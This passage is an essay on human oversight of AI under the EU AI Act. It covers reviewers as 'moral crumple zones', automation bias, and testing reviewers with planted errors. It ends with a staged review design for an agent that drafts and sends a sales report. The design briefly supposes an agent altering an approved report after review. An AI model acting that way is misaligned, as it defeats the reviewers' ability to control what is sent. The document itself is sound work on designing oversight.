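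A more serious criticism is that oversight can be unfair to the overseer. A human reviewer can take the blame for a system they don't control, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish.

Imagine a clerk who approves an AI system's rankings of job applicants. With 400 applications in a seven-hour day, the clerk has 63 seconds for each. The clerk sees a score but no reasons. Their manager wants a written explanation only when they disagree with the system. If the company rejects a good applicant, the clerk's name is on the decision.

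Defenders of the law can reply that this arrangement would break it, because the clerk lacks the support and, in practice, the authority that Article 26 requires. They can add that the Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles cover matters such as risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, and that Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain.

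This is a good reply to the claim that the law is meant to produce nominal reviewers, but it is less convincing about whether the law will prevent them. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have or what share of errors they should catch. Article 26 also lets organisations arrange their own staff and resources, including how many applications the clerk gets. The provider must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the organisation using the system controls much of what causes that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this uneven division of responsibility in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

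Knowing that a model is sometimes wrong may not help people much. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew this about GPT-4, but they were no more accurate than the model.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. If the clerk approves 12 of 20 deliberately spoiled rankings, the false acceptance rate is around 60%, and the company should stop treating the clerk's approval as a safeguard. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody can predict what the real ones will be. To find out whether the clerk has the authority to refuse a result, the company could look at what happened the last few times the clerk refused one.

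Tomašev and colleagues would also change the reviewer's work. They propose that the system let routine steps through and require a written justification only when the risk or uncertainty is high, because people who are constantly asked for approval start giving it out of habit. They suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do, to maintain their skill at judging the results. For long chains of agents, they propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. If the agent accepted liability, the company behind it would presumably pay, which would take some of the blame off the reviewer.

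### The sales report

The original request was to prepare and send the report in one go. The director can make it much safer by separating the two steps and confirming the source of the figures in between.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Read the sales records and write in one folder | Nobody | The agent wastes an hour |
| Confirming the source | State which database it used, on what date, and whether it deducted returns | An accountant, using the ledger and the sales policy | The ledger itself is wrong |
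| Sending | Prepare the email but not send it | The director, who sees the report and the list of recipients | The director thinks an unfair summary is fair |

The agent can draft freely because a bad draft does little harm. It doesn't need to ask about the length of the summary or the colour of a chart, since the director can change these later. But the director, or whoever manages the company's files, has to block access to the commission payments before the agent starts.

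Next, the accountant should calculate the total from the ledger before looking at the agent's figure, to avoid confirmation bias. If the two totals differ, one may include returns, and the director learns about the ambiguity while it is still easy to fix. If the agent couldn't reach the billing system and used an old export, the date will show it.

The mail system should then hold the message until the director approves it, and send exactly the approved version, so that the agent can't change the report after the review. The director should read the summary with the southern lead in mind, or ask somebody who knows what happened in the south that quarter.

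All this might take people half an hour, which still leaves most of the three hours the agent saves. It will fail if the leads expect the report at noon and the director isn't allowed to send it late, because the director will then probably approve whatever is ready just before noon.
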